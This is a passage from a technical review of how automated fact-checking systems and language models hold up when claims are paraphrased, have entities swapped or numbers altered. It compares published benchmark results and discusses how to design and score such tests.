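In Kim and colleagues' results, rewording badly hurt judgement as well as document search, which they call the weakest step. The table below gives the label accuracy of their two judging models, one built on BERT and the other on CorefBERT, a BERT variant trained to track which words refer to the same thing.

| Judging model | Evidence | Original claims | Colloquial claims | Loss in points |
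|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Found by WikiAPI | 67.5% | 53.2% | 14.3 |
| BERT | Gold evidence supplied | 69.7% | 57.3% | 12.4 |
| CorefBERT | Found by WikiAPI | 73.8% | 60.9% | 12.9 |
| CorefBERT | Gold evidence supplied | 77.5% | 67.7% | 9.8 |

Supplying the gold evidence removed only a small part of the loss. The FEVER score shows the harm to the search more clearly because it requires the right evidence as well as the right label. With WikiAPI and CorefBERT, it fell from 69.5% to 52.4%. The unfamiliar style can't fully explain the loss, because Kim and colleagues trained a separate copy of each system on colloquial claims. Some of the loss may come from real vagueness in those claims, and the manual check didn't cover the "not enough information" items.

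Poor search results can also make a much stronger model less accurate. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, using the same prompt each time. It got 87.3% right with gold evidence and 38.1% with passages from a word-matching search. With no evidence it got 81.0%, only four fewer claims than with gold evidence, which suggests that it could judge many of them from memory. The experiment didn't reword any claims, so it only indicates how much accuracy could fall if rewording made the search results worse.

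### Small edits with the evidence supplied

FactEval edits the claim but leaves the supplied evidence unchanged, to test judgement alone. Its 17 manipulations (16 according to the abstract) include contractions, synonyms, repeated words, typing errors, digits written as words, and letters replaced with look-alike symbols. Mamta and Cocarascu applied them to 9,999 FEVER claims, divided equally among the three verdicts. They tested a BERT model trained on FEVER and three language models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B).

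Here is the accuracy of three of the models, with no worked examples in the prompts for Llama and Mistral. Gemma is not included because the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether it did better with or without such examples.

| Edit | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 72.7% | 94.0% |
| Contractions ("did not" to "didn't") | 47.6% | 70.3% | 81.4% |
| Synonyms for adjectives | 46.8% | 69.7% | 81.4% |
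| Neighbouring characters swapped | 39.1% | 65.7% | 71.9% |
| Word order jumbled | 35.7% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Look-alike digits and symbols, 50% setting | 37.5% | 46.6% | 48.7% |

Replacing letters with look-alike digits and symbols, which turns "Mexican" into "M3xican", lowered Mistral's and BERT's scores the most. Jumbling the words lowered Llama's score slightly more than the look-alikes did. Neither edit is a paraphrase. Only contractions and synonyms come close among the edits in the table. Contractions lowered Mistral's score by 2.4 points and synonyms lowered it by 3.0. Even the synonym edit sometimes changes the meaning, as when it turns the film title "A Good Day to Die Hard" into "A nice Day to Die Hard".

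Llama and BERT lost much more on these light edits. Contracting words, expanding contractions and replacing adjectives lowered Llama to 47.6%, 47.3% and 46.8%, and BERT to 81.4%, 81.8% and 81.4%. The similar losses are odd because the edits affect different words, and none of them would change a claim such as "One Dance was by Drake". This suggests a shared cause, perhaps a difference in formatting, so it would be rash to conclude that apostrophes confuse BERT on one claim in eight.

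Asking Mistral to think step by step raised its accuracy on unedited claims to 81.1%, but contractions then lowered its accuracy by 5.1 points instead of 2.4. Training BERT on altered claims helped against only some edits. Its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 79.0% on a milder version of the look-alike edit, but stayed at about 72% on swapped characters.

### Results from 2026

Given gold evidence, the models researchers have tested now lose little accuracy when claims are paraphrased in ordinary ways. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, trained RoBERTa, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to label FEVER claims true or false. Neutral paraphrasing by a language model lowered their accuracy by 3.1 to 3.8 points, back-translation by 2.1 to 2.4, and informal restyling by 2.4 to 4.2. On FEVEROUS, a related collection with longer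 claims and more evidence for each, none of these edits lowered accuracy by more than 1.9 points. Random synonym substitution lowered accuracy on FEVER by 8.1 to 9.8 points, but it can easily change what a claim means.

Leite and colleagues report that persuasive rewriting reduced accuracy more than twice as much as earlier attacks such as synonym substitution and character edits. On FEVER with gold evidence, it reduced accuracy roughly four to six times as much as neutral paraphrasing did. The rewrites had to keep the original verdict but not the full meaning, so these losses don't measure sensitivity to wording alone.

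Wu and colleagues tested more recent models on claims about tables and figures from scientific papers. The 11 open models, which included Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, had 2 to 38 billion parameters. Fixing grammar or improving fluency had little effect, and most models showed no significant drop in accuracy under any kind of rewriting. Hedging was the exception, but it mainly affected the models' confidence rather than their final verdicts. A more cautious tone, such as "approximately 46.6%" for "46.6%", made every model more likely to answer "supported", whether or not the evidence supported the original claim. For the largest Gemma model, the average probability of that answer on refuted items rose from 0.315 to 0.393.

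That shift can be reasonable, because a hedged claim is easier to support. But if the evidence gives a very different number, adding "approximately" shouldn't make the claim more acceptable. Averages don't distinguish these two cases, so a tester would have to record how far the evidence was from each claim.

It is unclear whether paraphrasing still causes errors in the strongest models, because Wu and colleagues left out closed models and the experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 varied the evidence, not the wording. Rewording affects smaller models with gold evidence enough to be worth including as a control, but it is a minor source of error compared with bad search results.

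### Too much invariance

A verifier can also fail by keeping the same verdict when a claim's meaning changes. For example, "Peter Yates directed Bullitt and Phillip D'Antoni produced it" is true, but swapping the two names makes it false. Both versions contain exactly the same words, so a verifier that relies on shared words will give them the same verdict.

PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), a 2019 collection of sentence pairs, targets this error. The sentences in each pair share nearly all their words, but only some pairs have the same meaning, so a model can't use word overlap to identify the paraphrases. PAWS tests paraphrase detection, but the same design works for verifiers. It also exposes a problem with FactEval's jumbled claims, because random reordering can swap who did what, and a changed verdict may then be correct.

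A model can be stable under rewording without being good at checking claims. Rewriting barely affected the overall score of the smallest InternVL3 model in Wu and colleagues' study, which has 2 billion parameters, largely because the model hardly distinguished supported claims from refuted ones. On the original claims, its average probability of answering "supported" was 0.840 when the evidence supported the claim and 0.810 when the evidence refuted it. A contrast set with both a paraphrase and a scrambled version of each seed claim would reveal this weakness.

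## Swapping an entity for one easily confused with it

An entity is a person, place, organisation or work that a text refers to by name. Entity confusion replaces one entity in a claim with another and leaves the rest unchanged. The new claim reads as smoothly as the original, so a verifier has to notice that it's now about something else.

Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built *Halluverse-M3*, a collection of deliberately altered answers and summaries. They write a statement as ⟨r; e₁, …, eₖ; a⟩, where r is the relation, the e's are the entities, and a holds any attributes, such as a date, a quantity or a negation. They define an entity error as one that changes at least one e and keeps r and a. For example, "Peter Yates directed Steve McQueen in Bullitt" has the relation "directed" and three entities, and replacing any of the three with another name gives an entity error.

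### Five kinds of swap

Suppose the evidence is "Bullitt is a 1968 film directed by Peter Yates and produced by Phillip D'Antoni. The American actor Steve McQueen played the lead." It supports none of the edited claims below. The last column shows how many of the claim's main words also occur in the evidence.

| Replacement | Claim | Words found |
|---|---|---|
| None (seed claim) | Peter Yates directed Steve McQueen in Bullitt. | 6 of 6 |
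| Random entity of the same type | Marie Curie directed Steve McQueen in Bullitt. | 4 of 6 |
| Related entity from a knowledge graph | William Friedkin directed Steve McQueen in Bullitt. | 4 of 6 |
| Another entity from the same passage | Phillip D'Antoni directed Steve McQueen in Bullitt. | 6 of 6 |
| Namesake | Peter Yates directed the British filmmaker Steve McQueen in Bullitt. | 6 of 8 |
| Exchange of roles | Steve McQueen directed Peter Yates in Bullitt. | 6 of 6 |

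When the actor Steve McQueen is replaced in a claim about the film Bullitt, a verifier can reject Marie Curie without reading the evidence, because she was a physicist. William Friedkin is a better test because a knowledge graph, a database of entities joined by relations, would link him to Bullitt through Philip D'Antoni, who produced both Bullitt and Friedkin's The French Connection. D'Antoni is even harder to reject, since his name appears in the evidence next to the right film. Another substitute is the Steve McQueen who directed 12 Years a Slave, and only the words "British filmmaker" distinguish him from the actor.

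The five swaps are ordered by how much they require of a verifier that relies on wording. This order isn't based on measurements, which would require running all five on the same verifier.

Some evidence suggests that related entities are the more realistic choice. In *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, Das, Saha and Srihari (2023) had people check replies from a chatbot built on GPT-2 (2019) against a knowledge graph. Depending on how the chatbot chose its words, 8.8% to 15.5% of its replies contained a wrong entity that resembled the right one but lay outside its neighbourhood in the graph, while 3.5% to 9.8% contained a dissimilar entity from outside that neighbourhood. A test made only of random swaps would mostly cover the mistake that this old model made less often.

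To produce both kinds, Das and colleagues wrote out every fact in the graph about each entity and used a search engine to compare these descriptions. The closest match of the same type became the similar replacement, and the most distant became the dissimilar one. They call the similar replacement "soft" and the dissimilar one "hard", which is confusing because the similar one is probably harder to catch.

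### Why exchanging roles defeats word overlap

Let W(c) be the set of words in claim c, and W(e) the set of words in the evidence. A simple word-overlap verifier computes

S(c, e) = |W(c) ∩ W(e)| ÷ |W(c)|

and accepts the claim if S is high enough. Exchanging Yates and McQueen leaves W(c) as it was, so S doesn't change. Any verifier that uses only the set of words in the claim, however cleverly it weights them, therefore has a pair accuracy of zero wherever the correct verdicts differ.

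The D'Antoni claim also scores 6 out of 6, but only because this passage mentions him. If the passage named only the director and the star, that claim would score 4 and the seed claim would still score 6.

The method still fails if it counts pairs of neighbouring words. If we ignore small words such as "by" and "in", the evidence contains two of the seed claim's five pairs, "Peter Yates" and "Steve McQueen". It contains three of the false claim's five, those two and "directed Peter" (from "directed by Peter Yates"), so the false claim scores higher.

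Exchanging two entities in a claim works as a test only if the relation has a direction and each entity could fill either role. "Gosling co-starred with Crowe" fails the first condition because it means the same thing after the exchange. Das and colleagues describe an earlier method that could violate the second, since it swapped an entity with the object of one of its own facts. Applied to a film and its director, it could produce "Bullitt directed Peter Yates", which is nonsense whatever the evidence.

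### The substitution procedure

The usual recipe for automatic swaps comes from Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021 for research on question answering. It has four steps:

1. Tag the entities. A program marks each name in the text and gives it a type, such as person or place.
2. Choose a replacement of the same type, so that the sentence stays grammatical and roughly plausible.
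3. Replace every mention, including short forms. If "Peter Yates" changes and a later "Yates" doesn't, the text contradicts itself and gives the edit away.
4. Relabel the item with its new correct answer.

The original procedure edits the document and leaves the question unchanged. *Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used it to replace the correct answer in retrieved documents with a random entity of the same type, for instance Michael Jordan with Kobe Bryant. Relabelling is easy because the altered document contains the new answer.

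Hong and colleagues also tested whether models could pick out the altered documents. When a quarter of the documents were altered, a detector trained on such swaps caught 64.8% of them, and 95.8% of the documents it flagged were altered. GPT-3.5 (the 2022 version text-davinci-003), given a prompt, caught 51.0%, but only 32.3% of the documents it flagged were altered. Flagging documents at random would have been right 25% of the time. The trained detector may owe its high precision to learning how clumsy random swaps look. Hong and colleagues thought simple swaps were unrealistic, and had GPT-4 write a second set of contradictory documents.

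### When the new label is wrong

With claims, the fourth step is the difficult one, because a swap doesn't always turn a supported claim into a refuted one.

*Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026), a test set built from South African government texts, includes a statement that the Pretoria offices of SASSA, the social security agency, process social grant applications. The altered version changes Pretoria to Durban and counts as an error. Offices in both cities could do this work, though, so the original doesn't refute the altered version, which may well be true. Reviewers confirmed that each original was accurate and that each altered version contained exactly one change of the intended type, but the protocol doesn't include a check that the altered version is false.

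Whether a swap produces a contradiction depends on which entity the tester replaces. Suppose the evidence is that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm. Changing Ulm to Munich gives a refuted claim, because a person has only one birthplace. Changing Einstein to Niels Bohr gives "Niels Bohr was born in Ulm", on which the evidence is silent, because a city can be the birthplace of any number of people. The claim is false, but the correct verdict on this evidence is "not enough information". (An invented name makes silence almost certain, which is useful for writing claims that the evidence can't settle.)

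Changing Ulm to Germany leaves the claim true, as does replacing a name with another name for the same thing. A tester can filter out some of these cases automatically. For *ReFACT*, a test set of altered scientific answers, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) used an entailment model to discard replacements that were synonyms. Das and colleagues skipped any replacement that the knowledge graph linked directly to the original entity. This makes it less likely that the altered claim is still true, but graphs are incomplete, so a missing link doesn't prove that the claim is false.

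People still need to check the edits after filtering. In the final batch of 400 edits for ReFACT, only 57% of the entity replacements passed a human check for being both plausible and false. Some of the rest were incoherent rather than mislabelled, but a tester who relied on the program alone would have kept them all.

### How unanswerable items distort a score

In *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the entity-swapped questions. Its instructions required a replacement entity with its own answer to the question, but 45.6% of the 3,531 questions have no answer in Freebase. The other 1,920 could be answered, so a perfect system would score only 54.4% if every unanswerable question counted as a failure.

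The study ran these questions through GNN-RAG, a 2024 system that links names in the question to entries in Freebase, collects facts around those entries, ranks possible answers and passes them to a small language model, Llama 2 7B. GNN-RAG answered 52.9% of the original questions correctly and 0.31% of the swapped ones. Two other factors contributed to the near-zero score, so it doesn't by itself show a complete failure to reason about a new entity.

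One was the missing answers. The other was the first stage, where the name-linking program found a correct starting entry for 57.4% of the original questions and only 23.1% of the swapped ones. When the researchers supplied the right entry and collected facts directly around it, the score rose to 8.2% on all the questions and 14.1% on the answerable ones. (If every unanswerable question had scored zero, 8.2% overall would work out at 15.1%, so one of these figures may be slightly off.)

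The missing answers therefore lowered the repaired system's score considerably, but they don't explain the original collapse, because GNN-RAG with its own name-linking program scored only 0.31% even on the answerable questions. The study treats unanswerability as a compounding factor rather than the main cause, which seems right.

A second experiment, on questions about films, also suggests that the problem lies in the linking stage. Inserting a distracting entity into the question lowered the accuracy of an automatic linker by up to 22.7 percentage points. When the researchers supplied the right starting entries, the system lost only 0.9 points. A tester who wants to know whether a verifier can reason about a swapped entity should also supply the right entries, or at least report linking errors separately.

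### Two people with one name

Namesakes cause a further problem in texts with more than one claim. A common way to check a long answer is to split it into short statements, check each one and report the share that the evidence supports. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee pointed out that every statement can pass this check even though the answer as a whole is false.

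A short biography might read, "Steve McQueen starred in Bullitt. He later directed 12 Years a Slave." The checker turns the second sentence into "Steve McQueen directed 12 Years a Slave" and finds support for it on the filmmaker's page. It finds support for the first on the actor's page. Both statements are true of someone called Steve McQueen, but the biography is false because the actor and the filmmaker are different people.

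The checker has established that someone starred in Bullitt and that someone directed 12 Years a Slave, but the biography is correct only if the same person did both. The checker lost that requirement when it split the text and replaced "he" with a name that two people share.

The remedy is to decide which person the text is about before checking it, and to accept only evidence about that person. Suppose a biography has ten statements, six true of the actor and four true of the filmmaker. Checking each statement separately gives a score of 100%, but treating the actor as the subject gives 60%, assuming none of the other four is also true of him.

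Namesakes can also make a true claim look false, as with Hidey and colleagues' claim about the campaigner Kate Hudson. A good test set needs both true and false claims about namesakes. If all of them are false, a verifier can pass by rejecting any claim that contains a name shared by two Wikipedia pages.

### Are entity errors harder to catch than other errors?

ReFACT and Halluverse-M3 seem to give opposite answers, largely because they set different tasks.

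ReFACT contains 1,001 questions and answers from Reddit's r/AskScience forum. The language model Gemma 2 27B altered the answers, replacing an entity in 474 and negating a statement in 527. In one example, "your DNA" became "your RNA". The tested models receive the question and the altered answer, without evidence, and must mark the wrong part. Here is how often six of the nine models succeeded.

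| Model | Entity replacements located | Negations located |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7% | 59% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that all models locate negations much more easily than swapped entities, but in their results the two middle-sized Gemma models did slightly better on entities, as did two small Llama models that located almost nothing of either kind.

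The scoring also makes negations easier to get right. An answer counts as correct if the overlap between the marked text and the true error is at least half of the total text covered by either. A swapped entity is only a word or two long, so a small mistake in marking it can fail the model. If the error is "your RNA" and the model marks only "RNA", the overlap is three characters out of eight, which is too low. For a negation the error is the whole sentence, and leaving one word out of a long sentence would make almost no difference.

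Some failures were near misses of this kind. Llama 3.3 70B's average overlap on entities was 0.24, but it succeeded on only 13% of them, which could contribute at most 0.13, so the rest must have come from failures that partly overlapped the error. Across all the models, though, 90.6% of the wrongly marked passages didn't touch the error at all. So the scoring exaggerates the gap between entities and negations, but the models do locate entity errors poorly.

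Showing GPT-4o where the error was didn't help much either. When Wang and colleagues marked the wrong entity and asked for the right one, the model restored the original wording 28% of the time. They required an exact match, so an equally good synonym would have counted as a failure.

In Halluverse-M3, entity errors are the easiest to classify. Each model gets the original text and the altered one, and classifies the error as a changed entity, a changed relation or an invented statement. On English question answering, GPT-4o correctly classified 96.1% of entity errors, 86.7% of relation errors and 74.4% of invented statements. The order was the same for all 14 models, in both tasks and all four languages. On Hindi summaries, GPT-4o correctly classified 82.0% of entity errors.

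This task is classification, not detection, because the model is told that something is wrong and given the correct text for comparison. If one name differs between two otherwise identical sentences, the model can answer "entity" even if it can't tell which name is right. GPT-4o also wrote the errors, which Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge may have given it an advantage.

Labelling too many errors as "entity" would also inflate the score. Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025) found that GPT-4o often labelled invented statements as entity errors in *HalluVerse25*, an earlier set of 3,116 altered biographical sentences in English, Arabic and Turkish. If it did the same in the later set, it would have scored higher on entity errors and lower on invented statements. Some swaps in the earlier set are also easy to spot. One, in a sentence about an Indonesian religious organisation, changes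 the founder of Indonesia's National Awakening Party to the founder of the Democratic Party of Japan.

Multi-Hall-SA is closer to ordinary detection, because half of its 3,500 statements in each language are true. Of the 1,750 false ones, 486 have a wrong organisation or person, 474 a wrong place, 412 a wrong time and 378 a wrong number. Multi-Hall-SA puts places in a separate category, but HalluVerse25 counts a change from Ireland to New Zealand as an entity error, so "entity" covers different edits in the two sets. Many of the replacements in Multi-Hall-SA are also easier to confuse with the original than the Japanese party is. One statement replaces the Department of Home Affairs with the Department of Social Development as the issuer of identity documents, and reviewers sometimes disagreed about closely related departments.

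Ralethe and Buys's main finding is that language models detected up to 23.6% fewer errors in isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho than in English. They tested four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. Supplying relevant facts narrowed the gap by 59.4% on average, although Ralethe and Buys regard that as an upper limit on what a real search could achieve.

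These comparisons do not establish whether entity swaps are harder than other edits for a verifier that is given the evidence. Testing this would require matched edits to the same claims, with the same evidence and the same three verdicts. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the results do not cover the leading models of 2026.

### Silently correcting the source

A tester can also put the wrong entity in the source instead of the claim. Suppose the source states that the Department of Home Affairs issues identity documents, and the tester changes the department to Social Development. A language model asked to summarise the edited source might still write "Home Affairs" because it learned that fact in training. The summary would then be true but unsupported by the source.

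That is a fault if the task is to report what the source contains. Someone checking a draft for mistakes would read the summary and miss the error. The model's memory may also be out of date, since governments move duties between departments, in which case the "correction" replaces the right name with an old one. A better summary would give the department named in the source and add that it appears to be wrong.

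A verifier makes the same mistake if it accepts the "Home Affairs" summary as faithful to the edited source. It may have relied on memorized facts, as with the edited release year of The Nice Guys, or it may have failed to read the name. Adding a claim that repeats the planted error helps to tell these causes apart. A verifier that accepts both claims probably isn't distinguishing the names, while one that accepts only "Home Affairs" is relying on memorized facts.

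## Changing a number or a date

Unlike a wrong name, a wrong number can be close to the right one. The same number can also be written in many ways, such as "3.5%", "three point five percent" and "35 in every thousand". A verifier therefore has to work out the value in a claim and then decide whether it is close enough to the value in the evidence.

### Seven edits

Suppose the evidence gives the US unemployment rate for February 2020 as 3.5%, and the seed claim repeats this. A value-preserving edit produces a claim that is still consistent with 3.5%, and a value-changing edit produces one that isn't.

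| Edit | Value-preserving version | Value-changing version |
|---|---|---|
| Different value | None | 4.7% in February 2020 |
| Digits to words | three point five percent | thirty-five percent |
| "About" | about 3.5% | about 5% |
| Range | between 3% and 4% | between 5% and 6% |
| Negated value | None | −3.5% |
| Masked value | None | #### |
| Date recast by arithmetic | 3.5% in the month after January 2020 | 3.5% in the month after March 2020 |

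Aarnes and Setty used the first six in their 2025 study and in their 2026 follow-up, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*. Neither study tests date arithmetic, but Hu and colleagues did reword dates, for example by replacing "2008" with "before Obama's presidential election".

The evidence refutes most of the versions that change a value. The masked version is disputed. If the claim is moved to April, the correct verdict is "not enough information", because the evidence doesn't cover April and the rate can differ from month to month. If the date is itself the fact in question, as with a film's release year, changing it produces a refuted claim.

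Value-preserving edits are safe only on true seed claims, because they can make a false claim true. In the 2025 scheme, a range extends 10% either side of the original number, so a false claim that the rate was 3.8% would become "between 3.42% and 4.18%", which includes the true rate. Both studies would still label the edited claim "false", as they do every edited false claim. Aarnes and Setty checked the 2025 claims by hand, which may have removed such cases.

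### The claims behind both studies

Both studies use real claims from *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 15,514 numerical claims that 45 fact-checking organisations had already judged. About 58% are false, 19% true and 23% "conflicting". Its evidence comes from web searches that excluded more than 150 fact-checking sites, so that a verifier couldn't copy a published verdict. A successor, *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025), adds a shared collection of documents to search.

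Aarnes and Setty dropped the conflicting claims, so their verifiers choose between "true" and "false". In the 2026 study they supplied gold evidence throughout and removed the fact-checkers' summaries. The test set has 264 true and 615 false original claims. Editing the true ones produced 1,029 false claims and 545 that remained true.

### Learning to ignore the number

The 2026 study tests whether fine-tuning (extra training) helps a verifier detect changed numbers. It mainly uses models from the open Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and compares them with GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash without fine-tuning. The table shows the share of correct verdicts on claims that were originally true.

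| Verifier | Unedited | Edited, still true | Edited, now false | Edited, now false, without masked numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78.1% | 80.3% | 74.0% | about 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 73.6% | 73.9% | about 88% |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 86.4% | 84.9% | 62.8% | about 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on unedited claims | 95.8% | 95.8% | 8.7% | about 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on unedited and edited claims | 93.2% | 91.4% | 97.7% | about 97% |

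The last column is calculated from the study's results, with the other five edits weighted by their number of claims and unreadable answers excluded.

On an ordinary test, a model trained only on unedited claims accepted 95.8% of the true claims and rejected 96.8% of the false ones. But when the number in a true claim was changed to a false one, the model detected the error only 8.7% of the time. Even when a random number replaced the right one, it accepted 87.5% of the claims. The model had evidently learned to judge claims without checking the number, and nothing in its training had penalised that.

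Adding edited claims to the training data fixed this. (The study's headline figure of 98.7% comes from a version trained only on edited claims.) Training mattered more than size. The tuned models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters caught about 88% of the false edits and the tuned 4-billion model caught about 98%, while the untuned 32-billion model caught 68%.

The mix of training edits also matters. A model trained only on unedited claims and random replacements caught 80.6% of all false edits, but it accepted just 18.4% of true claims restated as a correct range. It had learned to reject any number that didn't match the evidence exactly. Similarly, a model trained without "about" edits caught 97.8% of false approximations but accepted only 54.0% of true ones. A developer who trains a model on edits that change a value therefore also needs edits of the same form that preserve it.

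The gain doesn't appear on every test set. On numerical claims from AVeriTeC, the tuned and untuned 8-billion-parameter models did not differ significantly in accuracy where both gave a readable verdict. The tuned model's advantage was that it always gave one, while the untuned model failed to on 37.5% of items. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

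### What the 74% measures

The headline comparison is between 74.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 97.7% for the tuned Qwen3-8B. Much of that gap comes from a single edit. Here are GPT-5.4 Pro's results on each kind of false claim:

| Edit | Claims | Correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 190 | 93.4% |
| "About" | 139 | 92.7% |
| Random value | 216 | 90.1% |
| Digits to words | 216 | 86.1% |
| Negated value | 52 | 39.2% |
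| Masked value | 216 | 17.0% |

The models couldn't answer "not enough information", which is arguably the better verdict on a masked number. They had to guess whether the tester counted a missing number as false, and the tuned model scored 100% because it had learned the answer in training. Without the masked claims, the gap between the two models shrinks from about 24 points to about 10.

An example from the 2025 study helps explain the low scores. One claim was that a state government had spent "more than $#########" on vehicles. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated the symbols as a placeholder, found a figure of more than $11 million in the evidence and accepted the claim. When the prompt included examples of altered numbers, the model labeled the same claim "inherently un-verifiable" and rejected it. That reasoning fits the label "not enough information" better than "false".

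In the 2025 study, masking and negating numbers also lowered the accuracy of leading commercial models by up to 62%. Models often read the minus sign in a claim such as "-4%" as a stray hyphen. This is a serious mistake in a claim about a growth rate, because the sign distinguishes growth from decline. But some quantities can't be negative, and for those the model may be right to treat the sign as a typing error.

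The remaining 10-point gap is harder to dismiss, because the tuned model caught more false claims while rejecting only 6.8% of the unedited true ones, compared with 21.9% for GPT-5.4 Pro. With masked numbers excluded, d′ is roughly 3.4 for the tuned model, 1.9 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 1.8 for the untuned Qwen3-8B. So GPT-5.4 Pro beats the untuned Qwen3-8B on false edits mostly because it rejects claims more readily.

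But the tuned model had an advantage because it was trained on QuanTemp, where it could learn how fact-checkers label borderline claims. Some claims labeled "true" are not strictly accurate. For example, the study opens with the claim that unemployment "fell to 3.5% in February 2020", which is labeled "true". According to the evidence, the rate was 3.5% that month, "unchanged from January 2020", so it didn't fall in February. A strict verifier could reasonably reject the claim, and the study doesn't report how many of GPT-5.4 Pro's rejections involved claims like this. GPT-5.4 Pro is the newest model in either study, so neither covers the leading models of late 2026.

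### Near misses

A tuned model might do well by recognising signs of editing instead of comparing values. To test this, the 2026 study sorted the edited claims by how far the new number was from the original:

relative distance = |new value − original value| ÷ |original value|

For a range, the distance is zero if the original value lies inside it; otherwise, it is the distance from the original value to the nearest end. The analysis covers 3,794 edited claims and excludes masked numbers.

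| Relative distance | Untuned Qwen3-8B | Tuned Qwen3-8B | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 96.1% | 5.9 | 60% |
| Up to 10% | 88.0% | 95.5% | 7.5 | 62% |
| 10–25% | 90.1% | 98.6% | 8.4 | 85% |
| 25–50% | 94.1% | 99.4% | 5.3 | 90% |
| 50–100% | 94.1% | 98.8% | 4.8 | 80% |
| Over 100% | 96.7% | 99.6% | 2.9 | 88% |

The model improved most on near misses, where the comparison is hardest. The researchers take this as evidence that it compares quantities. If it had only learned to spot artefacts, it should have improved about equally at every distance, or most where the new number was wildly implausible.

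Two facts weaken this argument. The untuned model made more errors on near misses, so tuning had more errors to remove there. But it removed a smaller share of them within 10% than at any greater distance (last column, calculated from the study's figures). Also, about 70% of the edited claims that the researchers tried to sort were already false before editing. "False" remains the expected answer for those claims whatever the new number, so they are a poor test of whether the model compared that number with the evidence.

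The results on true claims are better evidence. "Three point five percent" and "thirty-five percent" show the same signs of editing, but only the first matches the evidence. A model that only detected edits would treat them alike. The tuned model accepted 91.2% of true claims when the number was written correctly in words, and rejected 96.3% when it was replaced with a wrong number in words.

Models without this training seem to miss small changes. In the 2025 study, wrong numbers written in words were 10% above the original, while random replacements could be any number with the same count of digits. Llama 3.3 70B caught 68.5% of the wrong numbers in words and 91.1% of the random ones. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, caught 58.8% and 84.5%. Writing the correct number in words hardly affected either model, so the small size of the change was probably a larger problem than the wording.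 GPT-5 did much better on the wrong numbers in words, catching 86.4% of them and 89.2% of the random ones.

Some models detect the difference but still accept the claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, compared a claim of more than $330,000 per case with evidence of $300,000 and called the claim "essentially true".

Longer reasoning does not guarantee a better answer. Qwen3-32B was given a claim about 34,000 veterans and evidence that supported at most 23,000. It produced nearly 7,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, with 198 mentions of 23,000 and 135 of 34,000, and still got the verdict wrong. On average, it used about 876 reasoning tokens when it was wrong and 397 when it was right, though difficult claims may cause both the longer reasoning and the errors.

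### When the evidence changes instead

The 2026 study also tested the tuned model on edits to the evidence. It used VitaminC, which pairs each claim with a Wikipedia sentence before and after a revision. The researchers selected 5,227 pairs in which a changed number makes one version support the claim and the other refute it. The table gives Qwen3-8B's pair accuracy on this test and its ordinary accuracy on the QuanTemp claims.

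| Extra training | Pair accuracy, evidence edited | Accuracy, QuanTemp claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.25% | Not reported for this comparison |
| Unedited and edited claims | 54.45% | 97.52% |
| Revised evidence | 96.56% | 80.86% |
| Both | 97.15% | 98.20% |

Training on edited claims made the model much worse at this test. In 31.5% of pairs, it accepted the claim when given evidence that refutes it, and in 15.0% it rejected the claim when given evidence that supports it. For the untuned model, both figures were between 8% and 9%.

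In a typical mistake, the model judged that a film that took in "$24.9 million" had "grossed more than $25 million". It checked whether the two numbers were roughly equal, not whether the first was larger. This worked in training because most of the false edits moved the number far from the evidence, but it fails when a claim sets a bound and the evidence falls just short.

Prompting only partly reversed the decline. Instructions to extract and compare the numbers step by step lowered pair accuracy further, to 46.15%, while a prompt that explained the mistake about bounds raised it to 69.16%. With every prompt, the tuned model returned only a short verdict, whereas the untuned model first wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning. Some of the decline may therefore come from the tuned model no longer writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

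The change in evidence may also have contributed to the decline. Evidence is typically 26 words long in VitaminC and 535 in QuanTemp. According to the study, this difference makes its estimate of the decline conservative, but if the change puts the tuned model at a disadvantage, it would exaggerate the decline.

The model trained on both kinds of edit slightly outperformed each specialist on that specialist's own test, so the two skills don't conflict. But a developer who had tested only edited claims would have missed the damage.

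### What a correct check requires

Checking a number requires both finding the right value and reasoning about it. Hu and colleagues changed "$30" to "over $20", which is still true, or to "over $40", which is false. Across the search engines and language models they tested in 2024, numerical edits like these caused errors 52.1% of the time, more than any other kind of edit. But when the researchers replaced the number with a blank, Bing and Perplexity filled it in correctly every time. These systems are now old, but the experiment tests the two skills separately.

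The following items each test one part of that reasoning.

| What to check | Evidence | Claim | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | The bridge's main span is 1,280 metres long. | The main span is about 4,200 feet long. | Supported |
| Denominator | Only 8 million households earning up to $86,100, out of nearly 122 million in the lower income groups, face an average tax rise of $794. | Families making $86,000 see an average tax rise of $794. | Refuted |
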